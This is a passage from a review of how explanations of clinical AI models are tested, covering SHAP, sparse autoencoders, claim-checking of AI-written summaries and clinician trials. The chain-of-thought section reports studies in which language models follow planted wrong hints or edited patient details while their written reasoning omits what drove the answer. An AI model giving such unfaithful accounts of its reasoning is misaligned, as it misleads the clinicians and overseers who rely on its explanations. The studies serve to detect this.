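In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied CLMBR-T-Base, a health-record model with 141 million parameters that Stanford researchers trained on 2.57 million patients' records. They took its yes-or-no predictions of whether a patient would stay in hospital for at least a week and whether the patient would move to intensive care. They then trained a much smaller transformer to reproduce those predictions and ran SHAP on the smaller model. The record entries with the most influence on the smaller model's predictions were mainly vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature.

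The more closely the copy matches the original model, the more likely it is that these entries also influenced the original's predictions. For intensive care, the copy reproduced a quarter of the positive answers (a recall of 0.25). The reported accuracy and the size of the test set suggest that there were only four positives, of which the copy identified one. For long stays, the recall was 0.60. The copy could also process at most 2,048 events, while the average history had about 2,400. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two models as a limitation, but they also count the copy's higher score on long stays as a success. The copy is meant to make the same predictions as the original, including the mistakes, so a higher score is not evidence that it does.

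Huang and colleagues then checked the explanations against lists of clinically validated predictors. About 31% of the events that SHAP picked out for long stays were on the list, as were 27% of those for intensive care. They regard this as good alignment with clinical knowledge, but that is hard to judge without knowing what share of all events in the records are on the lists, since hospitals record heart rate and blood pressure constantly. More importantly, these percentages measure how clinically plausible the explanations are, so if the original model relied on a recording artefact, a faithful explanation would score worse than one that missed the artefact.

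LIME, an older and widely used method, builds a much simpler copy of the model for each patient. It creates many altered versions of the patient's record, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model only for records similar to that patient's. *Explainability in action* measured how often these copies gave the same answer as the model on four tabular medical datasets. They agreed in 92% to 98% of cases on three datasets but in only 54% on the fourth, which concerned diabetic eye disease. If a copy disagrees with the model about a patient, an explanation drawn from it can hardly account for the model's answer.

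### Asking what would change the result

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a record that would move the prediction across a threshold. Clinicians are used to this way of thinking, and it can reveal dependence on a combination of factors, which Shapley shares may not show. For model A in the table above, with a threshold of 5%, removing the diabetes lowers the predicted risk from 8% to 2%, and removing the weight loss lowers it to 3%. Either change cancels the flag, so the flag depends on the two together.

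But this patient already has two correct counterfactuals, and a patient with a long record may have hundreds. The software has to choose among them, and a search for small changes can easily produce a record that no real patient would have. A counterfactual is also not medical advice, because many inputs that help predict a disease are effects of it, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). High-calorie drinks might restore the patient's weight and lower the predicted risk, but they would not treat a tumour.

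To ask such questions of a model like Curiosity, one can edit the history, generate a new batch of simulated timelines and compare it with the original batch. With 60 timelines per batch, a fall in risk from 8% to 2% would mean about five timelines with cancer before the edit and one after it. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap of that size, so a reliable comparison needs far more timelines than a single forecast does.

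Timelines simulated from an unedited patient record show what the model predicts but not why. They are still good evidence that its predictions depend on the patient's history. Shmatko and colleagues simulated one future from age 60 for each of more than 63,000 people and compared groups who differed in smoking, alcohol use and body mass. The simulated differences in disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were close to the actual differences.

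### Looking for concepts inside the model

All these methods mainly relate a model's inputs to its outputs, but researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model. The simplest way is to map the medical codes using the list of numbers that the model has learned for each one. On Delphi-2M's map, the two types of diabetes lie beside the eye and nerve damage that they cause, and septicaemia and heart attack lie close to death. Such a map shows how the model represents each code in general, not what it computed for a particular patient.

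For that, researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders, a tool first developed for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each internal list of numbers, h, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z_1 × d_1 + z_2 × d_2 + … + z_K × d_K

Each d is a learned pattern, called a feature, and b is a constant. For any one event, nearly all the z values are zero, so only a few features are active. Ideally, each active feature corresponds to something a person can name.

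In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, inspired by Delphi-2M, on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 UK Biobank participants and found 7,712 features. On average, 15 to 21 features were active per event in each of the model's two layers. When they replaced the model's internal numbers with ones rebuilt from the features, its top prediction stayed the same in more than 98% of cases, so the features left out little that affected that prediction.

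Naming a feature after the diagnosis where it activates can miss part of what it represents. One feature was active almost only at diagnoses of acid reflux, but 99.6% of its activity occurred in people who also had gastritis or duodenitis. Reflux patients often have those conditions anyway, so Antal and colleagues calculated the share expected from the reflux diagnoses alone. It was only 31%, which means that the feature represents the combination. They tested this by editing records. Adding an earlier gastritis diagnosis switched the feature on in 98% of 128 records. Only 42 records had an earlier gastritis diagnosis to remove, but removing it switched the feature off in nearly all of them.

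Antal and colleagues looked for a simple rule to predict when each feature would be active, and scored the rules on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median score was 1.00 for features that represented a single diagnosis, 0.51 for those that depended on a patient's other diseases, and 0.32 for those that also depended on the timing of the diseases. Features that combine a patient's history, where an explanation would add most, are therefore harder to name than features that repeat a code already visible in the record.

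*TRAIL-UKB* also tests whether features influence predictions. Adding the patterns for asthma, reflux and appendicitis to the model's internal numbers raised its scores for those diseases, even at points in the record that concerned other diseases. The effect was therefore not limited to the contexts used to name the features.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) report less encouraging results for FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters that generates patient timelines as Curiosity does. They found features that look clinically coherent. One combined sedatives and opioids in the way typical of ventilated patients. Another combined a high white cell count with high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and was the best single predictor of death. But when they trained the autoencoder three times from different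 random starting points, only 21% of the features in the layer they studied most closely appeared every time. Antal and colleagues, who used different matching rules, found that 37% of their features appeared in all three runs and 53% in at least two. The health-record model stayed the same in both studies, so a hospital that retrained only its explanation software could get different concepts for the same prediction.

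Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to show that features do what their names suggest. Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, raises a blood measurement called the INR, and FlatASCEND's timelines reflect this. The researchers switched off the features associated with a high INR and generated new timelines for 200 patients. In three of four experiments, this changed the link between warfarin and INR more than switching off random features did on average, but the change was never clearly outside the range that random features produced.

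Rewriting a model's internal numbers as features can also lose information. For predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, FlatASCEND's original internal numbers gave an AUROC of 0.914 on one dataset. The features gave 0.836, less than the 0.864 from just counting the tokens in the record. On a second dataset the loss was small, from 0.880 to 0.871.

Using SHAP to score features instead of record entries would combine the approaches. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this outside medicine, in part on the sentiment of texts, by comparing the scores with the measured effects of features. Most of the associations were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The scores identified features fairly well when the researchers added a signal (an AUROC of 0.79) but performed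 close to chance when they removed one. If health-record models behave similarly, these explanations would be least reliable when a prediction depends on something missing from the record.

### Testing faithfulness by deletion

One way to check an explanation is to remove the entries it ranks highest and see how far the prediction moves. If it hardly moves, the explanation was wrong about what mattered. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, ran this test on nearly 75,000 intensive-care episodes from a Boston hospital's public databases. The models predicted death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of data. Because a blank can itself be informative, in the main test the researchers replaced each removed reading with the patient's nearest other reading of the same kind.

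TI-SAE is a sparse autoencoder whose features each cover a few variables over limited periods. Its developers compared it with attention, TimeSHAP (a version of SHAP for sequences), and integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each input as the record changes from a neutral baseline to the real one. The scores below are the average change in the prediction for three of the five models they tested, so higher is better.

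| Explanation method | Transformer | Same transformer, pretrained | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Random choice | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

Every method beat random choice, but their ranking depended on the model. TI-SAE did best on the transformers but tied for last, excluding random choice, on STraTS, a network that handles measurements differently. Attention scored almost two thirds lower on a pretrained transformer than on the same transformer without pretraining. A hospital can't take a method's good result on one health-record model as evidence that it will work on another.

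TI-SAE also had an advantage because Yeo and colleagues trained part of it to select features whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what the test measures. Four clinicians separately rated the names of 30 of its features, and their average scores ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. These ratings measure whether the names make clinical sense, so they can be high even when the deletion score is poor.

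There is less evidence for clinical text. *TT-XAI* (2025) used deletion to compare two versions of LIME on a model that predicts long hospital stays from notes. The version restricted to medical keywords did better. The test covered 20 patients, all of whom the model had classified correctly.

Deletion tests can miss the importance of information that a record repeats. Deleting the diabetes code may not change the prediction if metformin remains in the record, even though the prediction depends on the patient having diabetes. These tests also measure how the model responds to altered records, which may be unlike any in its training data.

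### Scrambling the model

A cruder test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, until none are left. A faithful explanation should degrade as the weights are replaced. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes some methods for explaining image models that still produce coherent, plausible pictures after the weights are completely random. These methods mostly trace the outlines of objects in the image, which don't depend on what the model has learned.

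An explanation of a health-record model could similarly reflect mainly the patient's record rather than the model. A method that always favours frequent or extreme measurements would give a sensible-looking list for almost any intensive-care patient. Developers could easily check for this by running their explanation software on a scrambled copy of their model, and a clinician who is shown an explanation could reasonably ask whether they ran that check.

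### Comparing explanations with each other

If two methods explain the same prediction differently, a clinician who sees only one explanation gets a partial account at best. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, cited in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), 84% of practitioners said they had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) measured how often explanations conflict, using records from two Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted whether an adult on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours, and another whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days. The team applied SHAP to a neural network and to a model built from decision trees, and a second attribution method, deep Taylor decomposition, to the neural network.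 For deterioration, the explanations agreed on the most important factor in 84% of cases, on the top two, ignoring order, in 20%, and on the top three in less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top factor in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%.

Some of the disagreement in these figures may have legitimate causes. Two equally accurate models can rely on different entries, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that SHAP gives different attributions for accurate models of different types. In that case both explanations could be faithful. Vital signs also overlap, so one list headed by breathing rate and another by oxygen level may point a doctor to the same problem. The methods also measure different things, so there was little reason to expect their results to match. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes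 prediction* found almost no correlation, 0.11 at most, between SHAP, LIME and a method that shuffles one input across all patients and records the loss of accuracy.

Disagreement between explanation methods is still a practical problem, because a clinician who sees "top three factors" on the screen cannot tell that another standard method would have listed different ones. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since methods can share a fault.

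### Comparing explanations with a known cause

Brankovic and colleagues were able to make an unusual check of explanations because the hospital's system recorded which vital sign had set off each deterioration alert. For correctly predicted alerts, they compared the top factor in the explanation with the recorded trigger. The two matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on the tree model, 69% for SHAP on the neural network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition.

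The tree model's figure is low mostly because of cases in which the top factor was the length of the patient's stay, which can never be a trigger. Without such cases, all three matched 75% to 80% of the time. But the tree model may have relied on length of stay. If so, SHAP explained the model correctly, and the mismatch shows that the prediction rested on a factor that doesn't help a doctor decide what to treat. The benchmark measures whether an explanation is useful to a doctor treating a patient, and it cannot distinguish a bad explanation from a faithful explanation of an unhelpful model.

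To separate them, researchers create artificial data in which they plant the cause, so they know the correct answer. These experiments exposed a fault in how nearly all the popular methods handle suppressor variables, which are inputs that are unrelated to the outcome but help the model remove noise from another input.

Take an invented blood marker. In healthy people it equals their age minus 50, and a certain disease adds 20 to it. The disease is equally common at every age. The best possible model subtracts the effect of age:

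score = marker − (age − 50)

Every patient with the disease scores 20 and every patient without it scores 0. Suppose the patients' average age is 60, half of them are ill, and we want to explain the score of an ill 70-year-old whose marker is 40. The average marker is 20 and the average score is 10, so SHAP, in its usual form, attributes +20 to the marker and −10 to age. Age has nothing to do with the disease, and the score doesn't vary with age among people who are equally ill. But a clinician who saw the −10 would naturally and wrongly conclude that being 70 makes the disease less likely, or that the model is biased against diagnosing older people.

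*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) showed in experiments that many popular methods do poorly on data of this kind, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived the fault mathematically for a simple two-input case. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the affected methods. For Shapley values, the result may depend on how one defines the prediction for an incomplete record. Haufe and colleagues also give a medical example like the one above, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model uses age to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure with age.

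SHAP's attribution to age describes the model correctly, because the formula does contain age. A deletion test would not catch the problem for the same reason, since changing the age changes the score. But Haufe and colleagues point out that people use attributions to judge whether the model has picked up a real sign of disease, whether it discriminates against a group, or what to treat. For each of these, it matters whether the highlighted entry is related to the outcome. These results are proofs of principle from simple, mostly linear examples, and they don't show how often suppressors mislead in real records. However, many medical measurements have normal ranges that depend on age, sex or kidney function, so a good health-record model ought to contain many such corrections.

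### Many patients or one

The methods have been most useful for finding faults, when researchers applied them to thousands of patients. SHAP values averaged over the Biobank volunteers helped to show that Delphi-2M depends on where a diagnosis was recorded. In *TRAIL-UKB*, one feature was active almost only for illnesses that volunteers had reported themselves, and mostly for those dated 1 July, which appears to have been filled in when the real date was unknown. Antal and colleagues confirmed that the feature responded to this date by changing the dates in the records. The feature switched off when they changed 1 July to 15 June, and it switched on in 91% of cases when they changed another date to 1 July.

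They also used their features to explain a weak classifier (AUROC 0.64) for treatment-resistant depression. Several of the ten features they selected as influential made clinical sense, such as anxiety, back pain and obesity. But one reflected diagnoses dated between 1997 and 2005, and another diagnoses recorded in primary care. Nobody has established that these two features are artefacts, but a developer could investigate them, for instance by checking whether the classifier works equally well in patients from other periods.

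An explanation can be fairly unreliable and still be valuable for this work. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of patients, and analysts can check any suspicion against the data, losing only some time if it is wrong.

When a clinician reads the explanation for a single patient, its errors can't average out as they can across many patients, and there is usually no recorded trigger or planted cause to check the listed factors against. A strange explanation is still worth following up because it may reveal a wrong entry in the record. But a sensible explanation is only weak evidence that the prediction is right, since a plausible list can come from a simplified copy that matches the model poorly, from a method that mostly reflects the record rather than the model, or from a faithful account of a model that is wrong about this patient.

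Brankovic and colleagues set three conditions for using explanations to guide treatment: sufficiently different methods agree, changing the factors they identify changes the model's output, and the changed output matches what happens in reality. Software can check the first two for an individual patient within minutes. Checking the third requires knowing how the same patient would have fared if those factors had been different, and no record contains that information.

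## Can written reasons from a language model be trusted?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a patient's chart, including the notes, and return a likely diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons. Such a paragraph is far easier to read than a list of attribution scores. Curiosity and Delphi-2M don't write prose, so the evidence on written reasons comes from language models.

Suppose a language model reads a 70-year-old woman's chart and writes that she probably has heart failure, because she is increasingly breathless, her ankles are swollen and her doctor started her on a diuretic in March. A clinician might want to know whether these facts are in her chart, whether they make heart failure likely given everything else about her, and whether they led the model to the diagnosis. Some of these can be true without the others. The facts could all be correct even though she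 has a different disease, or the model could have taken "heart failure" from a referral letter and then written reasons to support it.

### Checking a text claim by claim

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that checks a text about a patient against that patient's record. The researchers tested it on the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

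A language model first splits the text into atomic claims, which are simple sentences that each assert one thing. A six-sentence summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct became 30 claims, such as "The patient presented with vomiting." The software splits the patient's earlier notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 stored statements that are close in meaning or wording. The language model then compares the claim with these statements, labels it "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly backed) or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

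For this man, VeriFact labelled 27 claims as supported. It found no mention of vomiting or of a history of cardiomyopathy. It also rejected the claim that doctors had intubated him for worsening septic shock, because the nurses' notes recorded that he was intubated for a procedure. A busy reader could easily miss that error, since the man did have septic shock and doctors did intubate him, but not for that reason.

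*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset for measuring how well this works. It covers 100 patients from a public database of a Boston hospital's intensive-care records, each with one summary written by a doctor and another by a language model. The dataset contains 13,070 statements, and three clinicians labelled each one. The first round of labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours.

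On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact's best version matched the clinicians' majority label 92.7% of the time. The figure in the published paper is 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). Clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time, and Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But they compared VeriFact with a majority vote and the clinicians with one another, and individual colleagues make more mistakes than a majority does. Two clinicians who are each right 94% of the time on a yes-or-no label, and who err independently, agree with each other in only

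0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.89

or 89% of cases. The clinicians may therefore have been just as accurate as VeriFact.

These averages mostly reflect easy cases, since most claims in the AI-written summaries were supported. When at least one of the three clinicians labelled a claim "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only about a third of the time, so all three seldom agreed that a claim was wrong. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds timelines from psychiatric notes, reports a similar pattern for an AI checker. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the checker's agreement with clinicians was 0.986 for correct events but 0.669 for errors, which made up 4% of events. The lower figure matters more because a checker's purpose is to find errors.

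VeriFact can go wrong at each step. When it split a sentence that listed several tests and findings, it claimed that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which that scan cannot show. The search can miss the relevant note, and accuracy was still improving at the limit of 50 retrieved statements. The reason can be wrong even when the label is right. A worked example in the labelling instructions describes an HbA1c of 6.8% as normal, although 6.5% is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The example correctly rejects the claim that the patient's diabetes is poorly controlled, but its explanation would mislead a clinician who relied on it.

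On the doctors' own summaries, agreement was only about 79%, even with the two negative labels merged. The doctors had talked to patients and read notes that were missing from the database. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) likewise cautions that a fact without identified support may be a reasonable inference or appear in a document the software did not have. An unsupported claim therefore calls for further checking but does not prove that the model invented something.

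### What a citation to the chart proves

Some systems attach citations so that a clinician can check the source. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but deciding whether it supports the claim takes judgment. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests 14 language models on 222 questions about clinical guidelines, using software to check that each quotation matches its source word for word and a language model to judge whether it fully supports the claim.

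The distinction matters even more in charts, because notes often mention findings that the patient does not have. "No rectal bleeding" contains the words "rectal bleeding", and a note about bowel cancer may refer to the patient's mother. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from notes, therefore checks whether a passage asserts that the finding is currently true of this patient. It accepts a positive claim only if the notes support it and the claim passes a separate check of clinical validity. But it accepts a negative claim unless it finds contradicting evidence, so it could accept "no rectal bleeding" for a patient who was never asked about it.

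A genuine and relevant quotation from a chart can also be false, because charts contain errors. Clinicians carry old mistakes forward when they copy earlier notes, and AI now adds new ones. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes by three commercial AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the record. One note recorded an electrocardiogram as done when it was still to be booked. If a language model later cited that note as evidence that the test was done, VeriFact would label the claim as supported, because VeriFact treats the record as true. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies this kind of problem, in which one model overstates a diagnosis in a note that another model later reads.

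### Facts that the reasons leave out

Suppose the woman with swollen ankles also takes amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that often causes swelling, and had a normal result on a blood test that usually reads high in heart failure. If the model mentions neither, every claim in its explanation can still be correct and carry a valid citation. VeriFact cannot detect these omissions because it checks only what is in the text.

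Omissions are common in AI-written chart summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 such summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. A second language model that simply reads the text and looks for problems is a poor safeguard against them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges would give the flawed note a lower score in pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Across eight designs, the judges succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would succeed in 50%.

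Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two versions still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Physicians seem to be better than machines at spotting omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

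An explanation should leave out thousands of the facts in a chart, so a checker also needs to know which facts matter. *CARE* (2026) uses language models to rate the importance of each sentence in the source, and sets its thresholds with a statistical method designed to keep errors within a chosen limit. For OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues instead trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which of the notes' sentences doctors had included in their own summaries. For a new patient, OmitEHR takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and flags those that the AI-written summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its ten top-ranked flags for each of 25 stays, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline in which a language model rated importance.

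OmitEHR learns what doctors usually write down, which may not include the finding that counts against a particular diagnosis. MED-OMIT, an older method that Lin and colleagues describe, is closer to what a clinician checking a diagnosis needs, because it weights each missing fact by how much that fact would change a simulated list of possible diagnoses. A clinician who wants to test the case for heart failure still has to search the chart for evidence against it.

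### Whether the conclusion follows

A diagnosis also depends on general medical knowledge that the chart does not contain, such as how strongly swollen ankles suggest heart failure. Software can check some of this knowledge against reference works. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits a medical answer into claims, compares them with retrieved reference texts, rewrites the false ones and repeats this up to three times. It is harder to automatically check how a model weighs the facts about one patient against each other, and researchers mostly do this by comparing the model's conclusions with those of experts.

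Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested a system that used an open-weight language model to search patient records and answer questions with citations. The records came from patients at a Munich hospital with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years. The system answered 469 questions that oncologists had also answered independently. It agreed with the oncologists on 86.1% of simple look-ups, but only 65.1% of questions that required applying clinical criteria to several documents from different times.

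A senior haematologist then classified the disagreements between the system and the experts' reference answers in one run. In about a third, both answers were defensible, and in 11 of 115 the system was right and the reference answer was wrong. The system was wrong on 12.2% of questions, slightly less than the 13.6% on which the experts had disagreed with each other. But 58% of its errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements. Clinically significant errors were about as frequent among the look-ups (14 of 200) as among the most complex questions (7 of 90), so a clinician can't safely check only the difficult conclusions.

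### Whether the reasons produced the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A model can reach its answer for reasons that are not in the trace, even though the trace looks like a record of how it got there. Researchers test for this by changing something and checking whether the trace and the answer change with it.

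Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added hints to 100 medical exam questions and gave them to three leading models of 2025. A hint might read "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
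| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Following such a hint can be reasonable, since the person asking may know the answer. But the explanation then gave medical grounds for an option that the model had mostly rejected without the hint, and usually didn't mention the hint. Charts contain many similar hints. A referral letter with "?heart failure" in its first line could lead a model to that diagnosis, while its stated reasons might mention only the breathlessness and swollen ankles. A clinician would then mistake a repetition of the referring doctor's suspicion for independent confirmation.

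Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. The models did not start to favour option B when it was the correct answer to every example question. Afolabi and colleagues also cite MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark with seven kinds of hint. Its results showed a trade-off between performance and safety that no model handled well.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed details in the questions by swapping the patient's age or sex, turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or replacing "acute" with "chronic". When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, the model Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug.

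Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the edits found that 98.5% left the original answer defensible, so an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. But reasoning based on the patient's details should at least take account of the new ones. Across 11 models, the trace mentioned the changed detail in only 10.5% of cases. In 72.9%, the trace didn't mention the edit and the answer stayed the same. In the remaining 17% or so, the answer changed although the trace never mentioned the edit. These cases are the most worrying, because the written reasons omit what changed the answer. Some of the changes were also dangerous. One model reclassified an illness resembling sepsis as not urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

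Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning itself by cutting traces short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a decisive word, then had the model continue from the altered version. For 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one step at a time and found that only about 10% of steps affected the answer. These results show that the models could reach their answers without those steps. The steps may still have played a part in the original answers, because a model that still had the question could solve it again. Deletion tests of attribution methods have the same weakness when a record repeats information.

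Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the model's answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drove the answer. A decorative explanation may still help a reader spot a mistake.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to charts. Both studies used multiple-choice exam questions, which a model may answer from memory without reasoning. Xu and colleagues analysed traces from 11 small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but had not stored those models' traces. By December 2026, developers had released stronger models than any in either study, so the percentages may already be out of date. Until someone repeats the tests on current models with real charts, it would be unwise to assume that a written rationale shows how a model reached its diagnosis.

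Citations have the same limitation. *OmniTrace* (2026), a study outside medicine, tested whether the passages that models cited had influenced their answers. For some models and types of material, the cited passages mattered less than passages picked out by a separate attribution method, and for others they mattered more. Of 120 answers that cited a time span in an audio recording, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

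### When a chatbot explains another model's number

Suppose Curiosity estimates that a patient has a 12.5% risk of developing COPD within two years, and the doctor asks a chat assistant why. The assistant can read the estimate and the chart, but it did not run the simulations behind the estimate, so it can only infer what would usually put such a patient at risk. It might answer that the patient smokes and has had bronchitis repeatedly. It could easily give the same answer even if Curiosity's estimate had depended mainly on an order for a lung function test.

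A clinician can sometimes prove such an explanation wrong. Curiosity's first version received no clinical notes, so a cough that appears only in a note can't have contributed to its estimate. Delphi-2M receives no test results, so a blood test can't explain its number. But an explanation that mentions only information the model received may still be wrong.

A developer could give the assistant the model's attribution scores to put into words. The text would then be no more faithful to the model than the scores are, and the wording could add errors. For example, the assistant might turn a positive score for metformin into "metformin increased your risk", which suggests that the drug does harm.

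*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* combines a predictive model with explanations from a language model. Evaluators checked every item in those explanations against the source records. If an explanation mentioned a heart rate of 120, they looked for that reading, and if it mentioned homelessness, they checked that someone had documented it rather than the language model having inferred it from demographic data. This is a sensible safeguard against invented facts, but it doesn't show whether a documented fact, such as the heart rate, affected the predicted risk.

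### What a clinician can settle from the chart

A clinician can check the stated facts against the patient's chart and can usually judge whether the diagnosis follows from them, provided they also look for what the explanation left out. The chart contains no record of the model's computation, so finding out whether the stated reasons produced the answer requires experiments on the model.

Clinicians can check many diagnoses against the evidence, however the model reached them. If the woman's symptoms, blood test and heart scan establish heart failure, the diagnosis is sound even if the model took it from a referral letter. For a predicted risk, such evidence isn't enough. Smoking and repeated bronchitis make COPD more likely, but no clinician can work out from them that the risk is 12.5% rather than 4% or 30%, so the number remains unverified even when the facts are correct and the reasons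 sensible.

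## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

An explanation that misreports how the model worked might still help a clinician, for instance by pointing to a finding the clinician had overlooked, while a faithful one might make no difference or make a wrong answer more convincing. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give clinicians cases to decide and count the mistakes. Dozens of teams have done this, mostly with medical images and vignettes (short written accounts of a patient), but few have used predictions from health records.

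Clinicians in these studies may say they like or trust an explanation, follow the AI's advice more often because of it, or make correct decisions more often. Patients benefit only if clinicians make correct decisions more often, and neither liking an explanation nor following the AI guarantees that.

### How an explanation can raise accuracy and still do harm

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. An explanation can make this bias worse and still improve the average result. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a clinician is right after following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, so

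share of correct decisions = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

where q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is how often the clinician follows correct advice, and b is how often the clinician follows wrong advice. Here is an invented example of a persuasive explanation:

| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time |
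|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85% | 30% | 82% | 77.5% |
| AI with explanation | 95% | 45% | 87% | 75% |

The explanation makes the clinician 50% more likely to accept a mistake. An experiment with the better model would still show a gain of five percentage points. If a hospital then used the explanation with a model that performed badly on its patients, decisions would get worse.

The most informative experiments compare AI plus explanation with AI alone, and report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. A comparison with clinicians who had no AI cannot show what the explanation added, because the prediction alone may account for the whole difference.

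### A model biased on purpose

Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues published the first large test in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 clinicians who treat hospital patients in 13 US states and showed them nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician used the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. The clinicians assessed two vignettes without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. In six others they saw an AI model's estimates, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

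Three of those six vignettes included estimates from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model estimated a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old people.

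| Change from 73.0%, in percentage points | AI alone | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the standard model, heat maps added 1.5 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. With the biased models, they added an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are therefore compatible with the heat maps having no effect, slightly worsening the harm, or undoing more than half of it, but hardly with their undoing all of it.

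This result is discouraging because the heat maps did show evidence of the bias. They highlighted bone, suggesting that the model's prediction was not based on the lungs. Recognising this takes some knowledge of how such models go wrong, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so there was little opportunity to learn. An attribution list for a health-record model would at least name the entry, and "age" at the top of a list is easier to interpret than a coloured patch on a rib. This experiment did not test whether clinicians would act on such a list.

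### Small gains with images

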